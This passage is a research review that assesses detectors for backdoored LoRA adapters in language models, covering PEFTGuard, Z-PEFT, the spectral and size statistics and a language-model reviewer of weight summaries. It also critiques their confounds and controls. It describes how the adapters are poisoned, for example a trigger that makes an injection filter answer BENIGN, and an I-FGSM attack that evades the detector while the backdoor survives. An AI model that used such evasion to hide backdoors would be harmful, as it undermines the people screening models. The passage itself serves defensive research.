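The main limitation is that the tests share a benign set. When Sun and colleagues test a classifier on a new attack, only the backdoored adapters are of a new kind. The benign ones come from the same batch the classifier trained on, and some may have been in its training set. If Sun and colleagues split each collection separately at random, about 40 of the 50 benign test adapters for one attack would have been in the training portion for another. They do not state whether they used the same split for all four attacks, and the answer matters for both the accuracies and the AUCs. Either way, the tests don't measure how often a classifier would flag benign adapters from outside that batch.

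Sharing may also have affected the threshold. Three attacks supply 750 backdoored adapters but still only 250 benign ones. Unless Sun and colleagues rebalanced the data, the classifier trained on about three backdoored adapters for every benign one, which would make it more likely to flag an adapter. A score of 0.25 after balanced training corresponds to odds of one to three that the adapter is backdoored. The imbalance triples those odds, making them even and raising the score to 0.5. This has roughly the same effect as lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.25. Since the single-attack classifiers failed mostly by missing backdoors, this would raise accuracy even if the classifier were no better at distinguishing the new attack's adapters from benign ones. But the imbalance can't explain all of the results, because the versions with 68% and 91% accuracy trained on the same three attacks.

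Sun and colleagues may have chosen their method by looking at the test results. They compared averaging two classifiers with averaging three on Syntactic, the attack that was supposed to be unknown, and reported the version that scored best there. If that comparison guided the choice, the 91% for Syntactic is somewhat too high. The results for the other three attacks, which range from 90% to 95%, would be fairer because there is no sign that they tuned the method separately for those attacks. This kind of selection therefore probably doesn't account for most of the improvement.

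These accuracies are whole percentages with no reported spread, which suggests a single averaged classifier and 100 test adapters. If so, with 91 correct out of 100, the true accuracy could plausibly be between about 84% and 95%. Accuracy could also depend on which training checkpoints were averaged, since it is so sensitive here to small shifts in the scores. Sun and colleagues do not describe how they chose the checkpoints.

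Pitzalis and colleagues trained PEFTGuard on three AG News attacks and tested it on the fourth. This is only a partial check, because they worked within their 24-hour limit and do not mention contrastive training or averaging.

| Unseen attack | PEFTGuard with contrastive training and averaging, AUC | PEFTGuard with the 24-hour limit, AUC | Z-PEFT, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| InsertSent | 0.922 | 0.802 | 0.949 |
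| RIPPLES | 0.946 | 0.822 | 0.926 |
| Syntactic | 0.993 | 0.850 | 0.910 |
| StyleBkd | 0.989 | 0.884 | 0.989 |

The time-limited PEFTGuard was trained on three attacks, but for every unseen attack its AUC was lower than the best that Sun and colleagues had achieved by training on one other attack. The short training run probably explains some of this gap, so the table doesn't show how much contrastive training and averaging contribute. Z-PEFT uses a far simpler classifier and does about as well on average as the improved PEFTGuard, though the two groups may have used different test adapters.

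In a broader test, Pitzalis and colleagues trained Z-PEFT on a mixture of PADBench datasets, attacks, adapter methods and ranks, leaving out one configuration at a time. The AUC was between 0.878 and 0.998 on unseen AG News attacks but only 0.635 on toxic-backdoors-alpaca, even though the training mixture included toxic-backdoors-hard, which has the same source and the same kind of payload. Detectors trained on toxic-backdoors-alpaca itself made no errors on it. A detector trained on varied data can therefore still perform close to chance on a new attack, and the good results on AG News may not carry over to other tasks.

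## Replication across seeds, ranks and base models

PEFTGuard needs a separate classifier for each input size. Sun and colleagues tried to get around this by shrinking tensors from different base models to a common size, but they give no numbers for this attempt, and it is unclear whether such a classifier would work on a base model it wasn't trained on.

The result probably depends on how they shrank the tensors, since pooling had reduced accuracy in their tests of other architectures. Even when the tensors are the same size, row 100 of a query update in one model has no particular relation to row 100 in another, so a classifier trained on several models could learn a separate pattern for each one and still fail on a model it wasn't trained on.

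Llama-2-7B and Qwen1.5-7B-Chat have the same number of layers and the same size of query and value matrices, so a classifier for one can process adapters for the other without any shrinking. Sun and colleagues could have tested a classifier across the two models this way, but they don't report doing so.

Summary statistics avoid the input-size problem. Lelle tested whether they still reveal poisoning when the seed, rank or base model changes.

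### The spread of update sizes

Lelle used the prompt-injection filters described earlier, with the RFC citation as the trigger. Each adapter changes all seven matrices in each of the 28 layers of Qwen 2.5 1.5B, for a total of 196 updates. Lelle computed 19 statistics per adapter and tested each one alone, using a threshold and no trained classifier.

The most successful statistic starts with the size of each update:

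s = ‖BA‖_F / √(dk)

Here ‖BA‖_F is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and d and k are the numbers of rows and columns. Dividing by √(dk) makes s the root-mean-square size of an entry, so a matrix does not score higher just because it has more entries. The statistic is the standard deviation of s across the 196 updates, which measures how much they vary in size.

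Suppose an adapter has four updates with sizes 1, 1, 2 and 2, which have a standard deviation of 0.5. If poisoning raises the two larger sizes to 2.1, the standard deviation rises to 0.55. Multiplying all four sizes by 1.1 also gives 0.55, so a higher standard deviation can mean that only some updates grew or that all of them did.

Lelle compared 4 clean adapters with 30 poisoned ones, trained on 15 to 24 poisoned examples with three seeds at each count. The clean adapters scored between 10.24 × 10⁻⁵ and 10.52 × 10⁻⁵ and the poisoned ones between 10.62 × 10⁻⁵ and 11.19 × 10⁻⁵, so the AUC was 1.000. A threshold at the highest clean score flagged all 30 poisoned adapters, including six that Lelle's behavioural tests had missed when the test phrases were unlike the trigger.

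However, the statistic does not measure how well a backdoor works. Three other adapters, trained on 3, 5 and 10 poisoned examples, also scored above the threshold, although their attack success rates were no higher than a clean adapter's. The one trained on 10 poisoned examples scored 11.13, higher than any of the eight adapters trained on 15 or 20. Training on poisoned data evidently raises the statistic even when it does not produce a working backdoor.

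Statistics based on size did best in this test, while most measures of how concentrated the singular values are performed close to chance. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues had found concentration more informative than size. The difference may come from the benign adapters. Theirs were trained on eight datasets, and an update's size probably varies a lot between tasks. Lelle's benign adapters were all trained on the same data for one task, so even a 2 or 3% change in size could stand out.

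### The same test on a 7B model

Lelle then trained 4 clean and 19 poisoned adapters on Qwen 2.5 7B, with the same data, trigger, rank and number of training steps as before. The poisoned adapters each used between 3 and 50 poisoned examples. The larger model was easier to backdoor. With 15 poisoned examples, the mean attack success rate was 96%, compared with 31% on the 1.5B model.

Detection failed because the scores overlapped. The clean adapters scored between 5.78 and 6.32 and the poisoned ones between 5.73 and 6.42, for an AUC of about 0.64. None of the 19 statistics reached an AUC of 0.70. The best was the mean size of the feed-forward updates, which flagged 9 of the 19 poisoned adapters with the threshold set at the highest clean score.

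The main reason is that the seed affects the statistic more than the poison does:

| Seed | Range across all poison counts, including zero (10⁻⁵) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.73–6.00 |
| 2 | 6.14–6.38 |
| 42 | 6.23–6.42 |

Every adapter trained with seed 1 scored lower than every adapter trained with seed 2 or 42, whether or not it was poisoned. The lowest score at each poison count must therefore belong to seed 1, which makes it possible to follow that seed through Lelle's results:

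| Poisoned examples | Statistic for seed 1 (10⁻⁵) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.78 |
| 3 | 5.77 |
| 5 | 5.73 |
| 7 | 5.76 |
| 10 | 6.00 |
| 15 | 5.80 |

The last of these adapters had a backdoor that worked on at least 92% of triggered prompts, but it scored only 0.02 above the clean adapter with the same seed and below the other three clean adapters. With seven poisoned examples, the backdoor worked at least 58% of the time, but the adapter scored lower than the matching clean one. So even a defender who knew the seed and could train a matching clean adapter would have missed some working backdoors.

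Lelle summarizes the problem as a signal-to-noise ratio, which is the average shift caused by poisoning divided by the standard deviation of the clean adapters:

| | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of clean adapters (10⁻⁵) | 10.43 | 6.13 |
| Shift in poisoned adapters (10⁻⁵) | 0.46 | 0.053 |
| Standard deviation of clean adapters (10⁻⁵) | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 4.2 | 0.26 |

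The shift is almost nine times smaller on the larger model, and the noise is about twice as large. Even 0.26 may be too high. The four adapters with 20 or more poisoned examples all used seed 42, which tends to give the highest scores. The other 15 poisoned adapters use the three seeds equally, and their mean is 6.14, compared with a clean mean of 6.13. Nearly all of the small shift therefore comes from four adapters, and either the extra poisoned examples or the seed could have caused it.

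Lelle attributes the noise to the adapters' random initial weights. The experiment can't confirm this, because the same seed also fixes the order of the training data and the choice of examples to poison. It also can't show whether the signal weakens on larger models in general or only on this one.

### Ranks 8, 16 and 32

To test other ranks, Lelle trained twelve more adapters for the 1.5B model, six at rank 8 and six at rank 32. At each rank, three adapters were clean and three were trained on data with 25 poisoned examples.

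| Rank | Clean adapters (10⁻⁵) | Poisoned adapters (10⁻⁵) | Clean adapters flagged at the rank-16 threshold | Poisoned adapters flagged at the rank-16 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7.75–8.13 | 8.29–8.55 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| 16 | 10.24–10.52 | 10.62–11.19 | 0 of 4 | 30 of 30 |
| 32 | 12.55–12.81 | 13.04–13.43 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The statistic separated the poisoned adapters from the clean ones perfectly at each rank. This is good evidence despite the small numbers, because the statistic had already stood out in the rank-16 results. A useless statistic would put all three poisoned adapters above all three clean ones one time in 20 at a single rank, and one time in 400 at both new ranks. The separation held at rank 8 even though the backdoors there succeeded only 53% of the time.

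The rank-16 threshold missed every poisoned adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean adapter at rank 32. In contrast, Sun and colleagues moved PEFTGuard's classifier from rank 256 to other ranks without needing to adjust it.

A defender can read the rank from the configuration file and choose a threshold for that rank. Lelle also suggests correcting the statistic for rank and expects this to be easy. The simplest correction, dividing by some power of the rank, would not work on these adapters, because no single power lines up the gaps at all three ranks. Multiplying by the usual LoRA factor α/r would fail for the same reason, since α was 16 throughout and the factor therefore only divides by the rank, up to a constant.

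Rank is also the easiest setting to correct for. At rank 16, the gap between the highest clean score and the lowest poisoned score is about 1%. Lelle kept the learning rate and the length of training fixed, but both also affect the size of an update, and the configuration file normally does not record them.

### A second model family

Llama 3.2 1B comes from a different family and has 16 layers, so an adapter for it has 112 updates. Lelle trained three clean adapters and three with 25 poisoned examples. Two of the backdoors worked on most triggered prompts, and the other worked on fewer than a third of them.

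The spread of update sizes had an AUC of only 0.556. Four other statistics separated the six adapters perfectly, including the mean size of all updates. This table compares several statistics across all five groups of adapters:

| Statistic | Qwen 1.5B, rank 8 | Qwen 1.5B, rank 16 | Qwen 1.5B, rank 32 | Qwen 7B, rank 16 | Llama 1B, rank 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of update sizes | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.645 | 0.556 |
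| Mean size, all updates | 1.000 | 0.983 | 1.000 | 0.684 | 1.000 |
| Mean size, feed-forward updates | 1.000 | 0.992 | 1.000 | 0.697 | 1.000 |
| Mean size, attention updates | 0.889 | 0.900 | 1.000 | 0.605 | 1.000 |
| Ratio of attention size to feed-forward size | 0.778 | 0.992 | 0.667 | 0.526 | 0.778 |
| Mean entropy of singular values | 0.778 | 0.808 | 0.778 | 0.658 | 0.778 |

The perfect scores on Llama are weak evidence by themselves. With three adapters in each group, a useless statistic has a one in ten chance of separating the groups perfectly in one direction or the other, so about two of 19 useless statistics would do so. Lelle also trusts the overall pattern more than the exact AUCs.

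Results from the other groups do support using mean size. If Lelle had used the mean size of the feed-forward updates from the start, the AUC would have been at least 0.99 everywhere except on the 7B model, always with higher values in the poisoned adapters. But that choice is obvious only in hindsight, and it would still need a new threshold for each base model.

Lelle's behavioural test transferred much better. It measures how often test phrases change the adapter's verdict, and the threshold chosen on the 1.5B model correctly classified seven adapters for the 7B model and four for Llama. One likely reason is that a rate between 0 and 1 means the same thing on every model, whereas a typical update size does not. However, when Lelle tried a second trigger, a sentence about an administrator's override, and none of the test phrases resembled it, one of the two behavioural measures could not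 distinguish poisoned adapters from clean ones. Lelle does not report weight statistics for this trigger.

### Which updates grow

Poisoning enlarged some of the seven kinds of update more than others. The figures below show the growth in mean size from clean to poisoned adapters, using only the 7B adapters with at least 15 poisoned examples. Gate, up and down are the three feed-forward matrices.

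| Matrix | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 7B | Llama 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | +0.87% | +0.42% | +1.47% |
| Key | +1.14% | +0.13% | +1.61% |
| Value | +0.40% | +0.64% | +0.67% |
| Output | +1.40% | +1.06% | +0.99% |
| Gate | +2.91% | +0.77% | +4.11% |
| Up | +2.61% | +1.61% | +2.76% |
| Down | +1.87% | +0.86% | −1.23% |

The largest growth was always in a feed-forward matrix, but not always the same one.

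How much a matrix's updates grow is also a poor guide to where the backdoor operates. Lelle ran one poisoned adapter for the 1.5B model on 30 triggered prompts, replacing the outputs of one kind of matrix in four neighbouring layers with those from a clean adapter. The attack normally succeeded on 73% of these prompts. Replacing the down outputs in the most sensitive layers cut this to 3%, and replacing the gate outputs cut it to 10%. Replacing the value outputs never cut it below 47%. The down matrix mattered most for the backdoor even though its updates grew less than those of the other two feed-forward matrices.

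On adapters like Lelle's, a detector that uses only attention updates would lack the matrices where poisoning had the largest effect. It might still find the backdoor from the pattern of entries in the attention updates, which Lelle's size statistics don't measure.

### What four clean adapters can establish

Lelle sets the threshold at the highest score among the four clean adapters, so the false-positive rate on those adapters is always zero. The rate would be higher on new clean adapters. A fifth clean adapter from the same training process would have a one-in-five chance of scoring highest of the five and being flagged. When the threshold is set from three clean adapters, as in the rank and Llama tests, the chance is one in four.

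Small samples also make the negative result uncertain. With 4 clean and 19 poisoned adapters, a statistic with no ability to detect poisoning would reach an AUC of 0.645 or more about one time in five. The 7B results are therefore consistent with either no signal or a moderate one. Lelle is right that more clean adapters could not restore perfect separation, because the existing scores already overlap.

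A much larger clean sample is possible, at least with a small model. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) fine-tuned 320 clean versions of Gemma 3 270M, each with its own seed and data. A script summarized each version's weight changes on one page, and a language model read the page and judged whether the changes were suspicious. With a threshold fixed in advance, the language model flagged 7 of the 320 clean versions (2.2%), and the true false-positive rate is below 4.1% with 95% confidence. It also flagged 40 of 47 backdoored versions.

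Detection worked at least as well in a small replication on Gemma 3 1B, with all 9 backdoored versions flagged and none of the 27 clean ones. The entry that revealed the backdoor also stood out more from clean versions than it had on the smaller model, so a larger model does not always weaken the signal in the weights.

These were full fine-tunes, however, and the same method flagged none of 48 backdoored LoRA adapters. The adapters changed only attention matrices, so the half of the summary page that depends on changes to the last feed-forward block was empty. Bulut cautions that the result covers only one kind of summary and two LoRA configurations, and does not show that adapter weights are unreadable.

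### Whether more features would help

Lelle suggests two ways to recover the signal on the 7B model, one of which is to measure each adapter against a baseline of clean adapters trained with several seeds. For a single statistic, subtracting the same clean average from every score doesn't change the AUC, because the scores stay in the same order. To make a difference, the comparison would have to be made separately for each update, before combining the results.

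The other suggestion is to use several sizes together. Suppose a clean adapter has attention and feed-forward sizes of 10 and 20 when trained with one seed, and 12 and 24 with another. A poisoned adapter with sizes of 10 and 21 falls between the clean adapters on feed-forward size, but its ratio of feed-forward to attention size is 2.1, while theirs is 2. In this example, combining the sizes cancels the effect of the seed. Lelle's ratio statistic is a simple version of this idea, but its AUC on the 7B model was only 0.526.

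A classifier could look for better combinations among all 196 sizes, but 23 adapters are too few to test this. With more features than adapters, a linear classifier can almost always separate any two groups perfectly, even if the labels are random. A fair test would need far more adapters, with test seeds that do not appear in training.

Larger experiments suggest that combining features does help. Combining the twenty statistics used by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues produced no errors, although most were weak or moderate alone. They tested three base models with two to three billion parameters, but PEFTGuard also worked on Llama models with 7, 8 and 13 billion. Lelle's failure at 7B is therefore not evidence that backdoors in larger models leave no trace in the weights.

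However, Lelle's 7B adapters may simply be harder to classify. Of the 19 adapters, 15 were trained on data in which fewer than 3% of the examples were poisoned, compared with 5% in PADBench. Neither trained detector has been tested on Lelle's adapters.

A study of image models supports using the directions of weight updates instead of their sizes. In *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026) developed a screen for image adapters that could produce child sexual abuse material, and tested it only on harmless adapters. For each update, they take the leading left singular vector, the output direction the update strengthens most. This vector always has length 1, so multiplying the update by a constant does not change it.

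They randomly varied the rank, learning rate and optimizer between adapters. A simple classifier trained on these directions identified which of seven kinds of image an adapter had learned, with an average AUC of 0.979, compared with 0.850 for one trained on Frobenius norms. Predictions of the rank, learning rate or optimizer from the directions were close to chance. A detector trained on directions might therefore avoid Lelle's problem with thresholds at different ranks.

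The directions also perfectly separated 60 adapters with a hidden trigger from 60 without one. This comparison is less informative because the adapters with a trigger had also trained on ordinary images meant to make them look harmless.

Africa and colleagues repeated the method on three image models, and it worked well on each. But they had to train a separate detector for each model because the combined list of directions differs in length, with 12,480 numbers for one model, 58,368 for another and 83,200 for the third.

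### Differences between model families

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues examined whether poisoned adapters for different base models resemble one another. They took 2,104 adapters for Qwen, Llama and Gemma and averaged each of their five statistics over all of an adapter's updates, which gave five numbers per adapter instead of the twenty their detector uses. They standardized these numbers and measured the cosine similarity between pairs of adapters, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite.

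The average similarity was 0.322 between adapters of the same base model and −0.154 between adapters of different base models. The base model affected the statistics more than poisoning did, and the researchers conclude that there is no "universal poison cluster".

Standardizing subtracts the overall average, which puts groups that differ on different sides of it, so the negative similarity between families does not mean that they are opposites. For three equally large and equally spaced groups with a similarity of 0.322 within each, this alone would produce a similarity of about −0.16 between groups, almost exactly the reported value.

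A threshold learned on one family would probably fail on another for the same reason that Lelle's rank-16 threshold failed at rank 32. The difference between families could put all the new adapters, clean and poisoned, on the same side of the threshold.

The families may still have something in common, since for every pair of families, two benign adapters or two poisoned ones were more similar on average than one of each. A defender could try to use this by subtracting the average of each family's benign adapters, then training a classifier on two families and testing it on the third. This would require only benign adapters for the new base model, which are easier to obtain than backdoored ones. It might work for only some statistics, because whether a higher or lower value indicates poisoning can differ between models. Neither Lelle nor Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues report such a test.

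## Whether the signal is the backdoor or the training recipe

The backdoored adapters in these benchmarks differ from the benign ones in more than their backdoors. In the StyleBkd attack on AG News, for example, 5% of the training examples are news items rewritten in a biblical style and labelled "World", whatever their subject. The adapter is therefore trained on archaic prose and wrong labels, and it usually also learns the backdoor, which is to label biblical-style text "World". A classifier could separate backdoored adapters from benign ones by the effect of the prose, the wrong labels or the backdoor on the weights, and it would do equally well on held-out adapters in each case.

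Whether a classifier detects the backdoor or the training recipe would matter when it screens adapters from unknown sources. A classifier that had learned to detect archaic prose would flag a harmless adapter for translating old texts, and one that had learned to detect wrong labels would flag an adapter trained on carelessly labelled data. Both might miss a backdoor installed with another kind of data.

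### Detection when the backdoor barely works

If a classifier responds to the backdoor itself, it should have more trouble detecting weak backdoors than strong ones. PADBench includes some very weak backdoors, and PEFTGuard detects them at least as well as the strong ones. Each row below is for a separate classifier, trained and tested on the same kind of adapter.

| Adapters | Attack success rate | Detection accuracy |
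|---|---|---|
| AdaLoRA, Llama-2-7B, toxic-backdoors-hard | 11.2% | 100.00% |
| LoRA, Flan-T5-XL, toxic-backdoors-hard | 47.9% | 100.00% |
| LoRA, ChatGLM-6B-v2, toxic-backdoors-hard | 64.1% | 99.33% |
| LoRA, Qwen1.5-7B-Chat, toxic-backdoors-hard | 67.7% | 100.00% |
| LoRA, Llama-2-7B, AG News with InsertSent | 96.9% | 98.33% |
| LoRA, RoBERTa-base, IMDB with InsertSent | 100.0% | 98.33% |

The AdaLoRA figure of 11.2% is an average over 250 adapters, so a few of them could have strong backdoors. At most 56 can have a success rate of 50% or more, because 57 would raise the average above 11.2% even if the backdoor never worked in the others. Most of the AdaLoRA adapters that PEFTGuard labelled "backdoored" therefore respond normally to most triggered inputs. Sun and colleagues don't report how often benign adapters produce toxic text on the same inputs, so the backdoor's own contribution may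 be less than 11.2%.

Sun and colleagues included weak backdoors on purpose, arguing that an adapter with a low success rate can still produce harmful text and that PEFTGuard should catch it. That is reasonable, since few users would accept toxic output from one triggered input in nine. A weak backdoor might also leave a clear mark in the weights. However, the classifier would get the same result if it detected training on poisoned data, whether or not that training produced a backdoor.

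Lelle's results on the 1.5B model give some support to this second reading, because all three poisoned adapters without a working backdoor scored above the four clean ones. If poisoning had no effect on the scores, this would happen one time in 35. The three adapters came from a sweep with a single seed, so the evidence is weaker than that figure suggests.

In the main PADBench experiment on Llama-2-7B, all of PEFTGuard's errors were on AG News or IMDB, where the payload is an ordinary label such as "World". It made none on SQuAD, where the payload is "idiot", or on the two toxic datasets. Pitzalis and colleagues' detector, Z-PEFT, showed nearly the same pattern on familiar configurations: it was perfect on SQuAD and both toxic datasets, apart from the rank-2,048 adapters, and imperfect on most of the AG News and IMDB collections.

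In the collections that are easiest to classify, the backdoored adapters learned from text that the benign adapters were probably not trained on. This is consistent with a classifier that detects unusual training data. Another possible explanation is that toxic answers change the weights more because they are longer than one-word labels.

### What the benign adapters learned from

The two toxic datasets come with poisoned examples already mixed in, so training benign adapters requires removing those examples or finding clean data elsewhere. Sun and colleagues write only that they drew random subsets of the original task dataset to form the benign and backdoored training sets. If they removed the poisoned examples, the benign and backdoored sets differ in toxic text as well as in the trigger. If they used a separate clean dataset, the sets may also differ in other ways, such as formatting.

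A classifier could plausibly detect that an adapter was trained on toxic data even if the adapter has no backdoor. Paul's adapters, described earlier, had no triggers, but their spectral statistics still showed whether they had learned to prefer harmful answers or unhelpful ones.

The AG News and IMDB comparisons are better controlled because the benign and backdoored adapters were trained on random subsets of the same dataset, so a difference in subject matter can't explain those results. But the labels still differ. If the four AG News topics are equally common, poisoning 5% of the examples by relabelling items from the other three topics as "World" raises the share with that label from 25% to 30%.

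All four attacks on AG News use this payload, so they all shift the labels toward "World". When a classifier trained on three of the attacks detects the fourth, it may partly be detecting that shift. Testing benign adapters trained on data that is 30% genuine world news would show whether the shift alone raises the score.

The main uncertainty about the twenty-number detector is where the poisoned adapters' data came from. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues trained benign adapters on eight datasets but do not name the source for the poisoned ones. If the poisoned adapters were trained on one of those eight, the choice of dataset can't explain the perfect detection, because 50 benign calibration adapters were trained on the same one. If they were trained on a ninth dataset, the detector could have succeeded by detecting that dataset rather than the backdoor.

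The five-number version failed on AG News, where both groups share a dataset. We would expect this if it had earlier relied on differences between datasets, but its use of a single layer could explain the failure by itself.

Lelle's adapters come closest to a controlled comparison. Each poisoned training set is the complete clean set plus a few added examples, and the training settings are the same. Every run stops after 200 steps of 16 examples, so the poisoned runs train on slightly fewer clean examples. With 25 poisoned examples in the set, about 3,060 of the 3,200 examples used in training are clean. This difference seems too small to matter much.

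On the 1.5B model, adding poisoned examples was enough to change the weights detectably. On the 7B model, variation between seeds hid any such change. The 1.5B result doesn't show that the backdoor itself caused the change. Each added example is a copy of a hostile prompt with a trigger phrase and the label BENIGN, while the original is in the same training set with the label INJECTION. Fitting these contradictory labels might enlarge the updates even without the trigger phrase.

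Backdooring can also have side effects that a classifier might detect. The LessWrong post *can we find whether models have been backdoored* describes a benchmark of backdoored language models and reports that simple backdooring techniques often damage a model enough to make it undeployable. For example, the backdoored models were much more susceptible to ordinary jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training). A detector that relied on this damage would work well against clumsy attackers but might miss careful ones. In PADBench's task datasets, any damage is too small to show up in ordinary accuracy.

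### Looking for the payload in the weights

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues directly tested whether the payload is visible in an adapter's weights, using Llama-3.2-3B adapters whose payload is a word from the "HACK" family, such as "HACKED".

The test uses the output projection at layer 21, which adds its result to the model's running internal state. The model later converts that state into a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. Applying the same conversion to a direction in the internal state shows which tokens that direction makes more likely.

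The researchers took the direction with the largest singular value in each output update and listed the 20 tokens it favours most. They then recorded the position of the first payload token on the list, or 21 if the list contained none.

| Adapters | Average position of the payload |
|---|---|
| Benign | 21.0 |
| 1% poisoned | 20.35 |
| 3% poisoned | 9.59 |
| 5% poisoned | 4.75 |

At 3% and 5%, the strongest direction is clearly related to the payload. This is the best evidence that poisoning leaves a trace specific to the backdoor, since a change of dataset or formatting would not favour "HACKED".

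At a 1% poisoning rate, the payload is almost always missing. If it ranked tenth whenever it appeared, an average rank of 20.35 would mean it appeared in only about 6% of the adapters. Yet the detector made no errors on the test set, which includes adapters poisoned at this rate. If the three poisoning rates are equally common, the detector correctly flagged about 17 Llama adapters poisoned at 1%, most of which probably had no visible payload.

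The payload could be in a weaker direction or in one of the other three updates, where this test would not detect it. Alternatively, the detector may respond to a more general effect of the poisoned training.

Even the results at 3% and 5% don't show what the detector uses. Sixteen of its twenty statistics depend only on the singular values, which measure how strong each direction is, not which words it favours. An update that favoured "HELLO" just as strongly could have the same singular values. The other four, the kurtosis values, don't identify words either.

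### Changing the verdict while the backdoor still works

Another way to find out what a classifier detects is to alter an adapter and see whether the verdict and the backdoor change together. Sun and colleagues did this with backdoored IMDB adapters to test whether an attacker could evade PEFTGuard. Their attacker trains a copy of the classifier on the same data, then changes an adapter's weights in small steps that lower its backdoor score. In one version of this attack, called I-FGSM, they tried three limits on the size of the change:

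| Limit on the change | Adapters that evade PEFTGuard | Accuracy on ordinary reviews | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0% | 97.1% | 99.9% |
| 0.0001 | 16% | 97.1% | 98.3% |
| 0.001 | 65% | 97.1% | 79.1% |
| 0.005 | 100% | 96.9% | 45.5% |

In the third row, 65% of the adapters evade detection, but the average backdoor success rate is still 79.1%. Broken backdoors therefore can't fully explain the evasion. Even if the backdoor worked every time in the 35% that PEFTGuard caught, the evading adapters would need an average success rate of about 68% to bring the overall figure to 79.1%.

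The classifier's output can therefore change while most of the backdoor remains. Sun and colleagues conclude that an attacker must sacrifice a lot to evade detection. Larger changes to the adapter do weaken the backdoor, but accuracy on ordinary reviews hardly fell in these I-FGSM tests.

Small, carefully chosen changes can fool most neural networks, including ones that have learned the right features. Fooling PEFTGuard this way therefore doesn't prove that it detects something unrelated to the backdoor.

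Sun and colleagues also added random noise to the weights. PEFTGuard still flagged every backdoored adapter, even with enough noise to cut the adapted models' accuracy on ordinary reviews to 64.6%. They present this as evidence of robustness, but they don't report results for benign adapters with the same noise. A classifier that flagged every noisy adapter would have produced the same result.

### A language model as the reviewer

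Unlike a trained classifier, the reviewer in Bulut's November 2026 study never learns from labelled backdoored models. A script lists on one page the words that a fine-tune's weight changes favour. The reviewer, the language model GPT-6 Astra, reads this page and a short brief stating what the fine-tune was supposed to change, then judges whether the fine-tune does anything else that matters for security.

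The fine-tuned models write code that sends web requests. When a prompt contains a certain project name, a backdoored model writes code that sends the request to an address ending in ".invalid" instead of ".test". Bulut counted a model as backdoored only if this happened on at least 95% of test prompts containing the name. Bulut therefore labels models by their behavior, while PADBench labels them by how the researchers trained them.

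The study includes 48 backdoored LoRA adapters and 48 clean ones. The adapters use eight seeds and two configurations, one with rank 8 on all four attention projections and one with rank 16 on the query and value projections. The language model flagged none of the 96 adapters when given the page about the weights.

It did far better with a page about the model's outputs. A script makes this page by running the base model and the fine-tuned model once each on six ordinary tasks with reference answers, then listing the words that fine-tuning made at least twice as likely. None of the tasks contains the trigger.

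| What the reviewer used | Backdoored adapters flagged | Clean adapters flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, page about the weights | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
| Language model, page about the outputs | 41 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Simple script, same comparison of outputs | 25 of 48 | 0 of 48 |

The backdoors worked, and they slightly changed the models' predictions even without the trigger. But the weight pages contained almost nothing about them. Only 7 of the 48 pages for backdoored adapters included a form of the word "invalid", and all 7 were for rank-8 adapters.

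Bulut notes that the result covers only one page format and two LoRA configurations, but it still makes the near-perfect scores of trained classifiers harder to interpret. Those classifiers might detect traces of a backdoor that can't easily be expressed as a list of words, or they might detect differences in the training recipe. Training PEFTGuard or the spectral detector on adapters like Bulut's, with verified backdoors and shared seeds, would be a useful next test.

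### Controls that would separate the explanations

The most informative controls are benign adapters that share one feature with the backdoored ones. A researcher would train a detector as usual, then count how many of these new adapters it flags.

| Control adapter | How to make it | What frequent flags would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger without payload | Add the trigger to 5% of the inputs but keep the correct answers | The detector responds to unusual input text |
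| Payload without trigger | Give toxic or wrong answers to 5% of ordinary inputs | The detector responds to toxic text or label errors |
| Narrow training data | Train on a small, specialized but harmless dataset | The detector responds to narrow training |
| Harmless conditional rule | Teach the adapter to add a company's name when a certain phrase appears | The detector responds to conditional rules in general |
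| Repaired adapter | Train a backdoored adapter on clean data until the backdoor stops working | The detector responds to traces of earlier training |

(An adapter that gives toxic answers without a trigger is harmless only in the sense that it has no backdoor. A hub might well want to flag it for other reasons.)

A test of the repaired adapter would be easy to add to existing work. When Sun and colleagues fine-tuned a backdoored IMDB model on clean reviews, the attack success rate fell from 100% to 9.8%, but they do not report whether PEFTGuard would still have flagged the repaired adapter.

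Matched pairs would help with all of these comparisons. For each seed, a researcher would train one clean and one poisoned adapter with the same settings and examples, apart from the poisoned ones. Both adapters in a pair should go into the same part of the split, so that the classifier is never tested on an adapter whose counterpart was in its training data.

Bulut ran several controls of this kind, but on full fine-tunes instead of adapters. In the matched sets, the backdoored model and its clean partner have the same seed and the same tasks, including the tasks that contain the trigger phrase. Only the answers to those tasks differ. Two other kinds of clean model learned to write ".invalid" addresses, but only when the task asked for one. For 40 of the 47 backdoored models, the reviewer flagged the backdoored model and none of its three clean partners.

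The control for unusual words was weaker than planned. Of 736 models trained to write ".invalid" on request, only 2 had the word on their weight page. The base model could already write such addresses when asked, so the extra training probably taught it nothing new. A good control adapter has to learn something, because otherwise there is little to detect in its weights.

Bulut also taught models harmless hidden rules, such as renaming a variable when the trigger phrase appeared. The reviewer flagged none of the 16 that learned their rule properly, though with so few models the true false-positive rate could be as high as 21%. Its instructions also said that changes of style and naming are not security-relevant, guidance that PEFTGuard and the spectral detectors don't get.

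As far as Bulut knows, no earlier detector was tested on clean models with a harmless rule that changes the output as narrowly as a backdoor does. The nearest cases are the tests of a detector called TRACE, which compared harmful fine-tunes with matched ones that learned to refuse requests, and some rounds of the US government's TrojAI programme, which included clean models whose inputs contained trigger-like patterns that did not affect the output.

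A harmless rule is also the hardest case in principle, because its mechanism in the weights could be the same as a backdoor's. For example, a company may want its adapter to behave differently when a code word appears. A detector needs to know what the adapter is supposed to do to tell such a rule from a backdoor. When Bulut changed the brief to allow the redirect to ".invalid" addresses, the reviewer flagged only 1 of the 47 backdoored models, down from 40.

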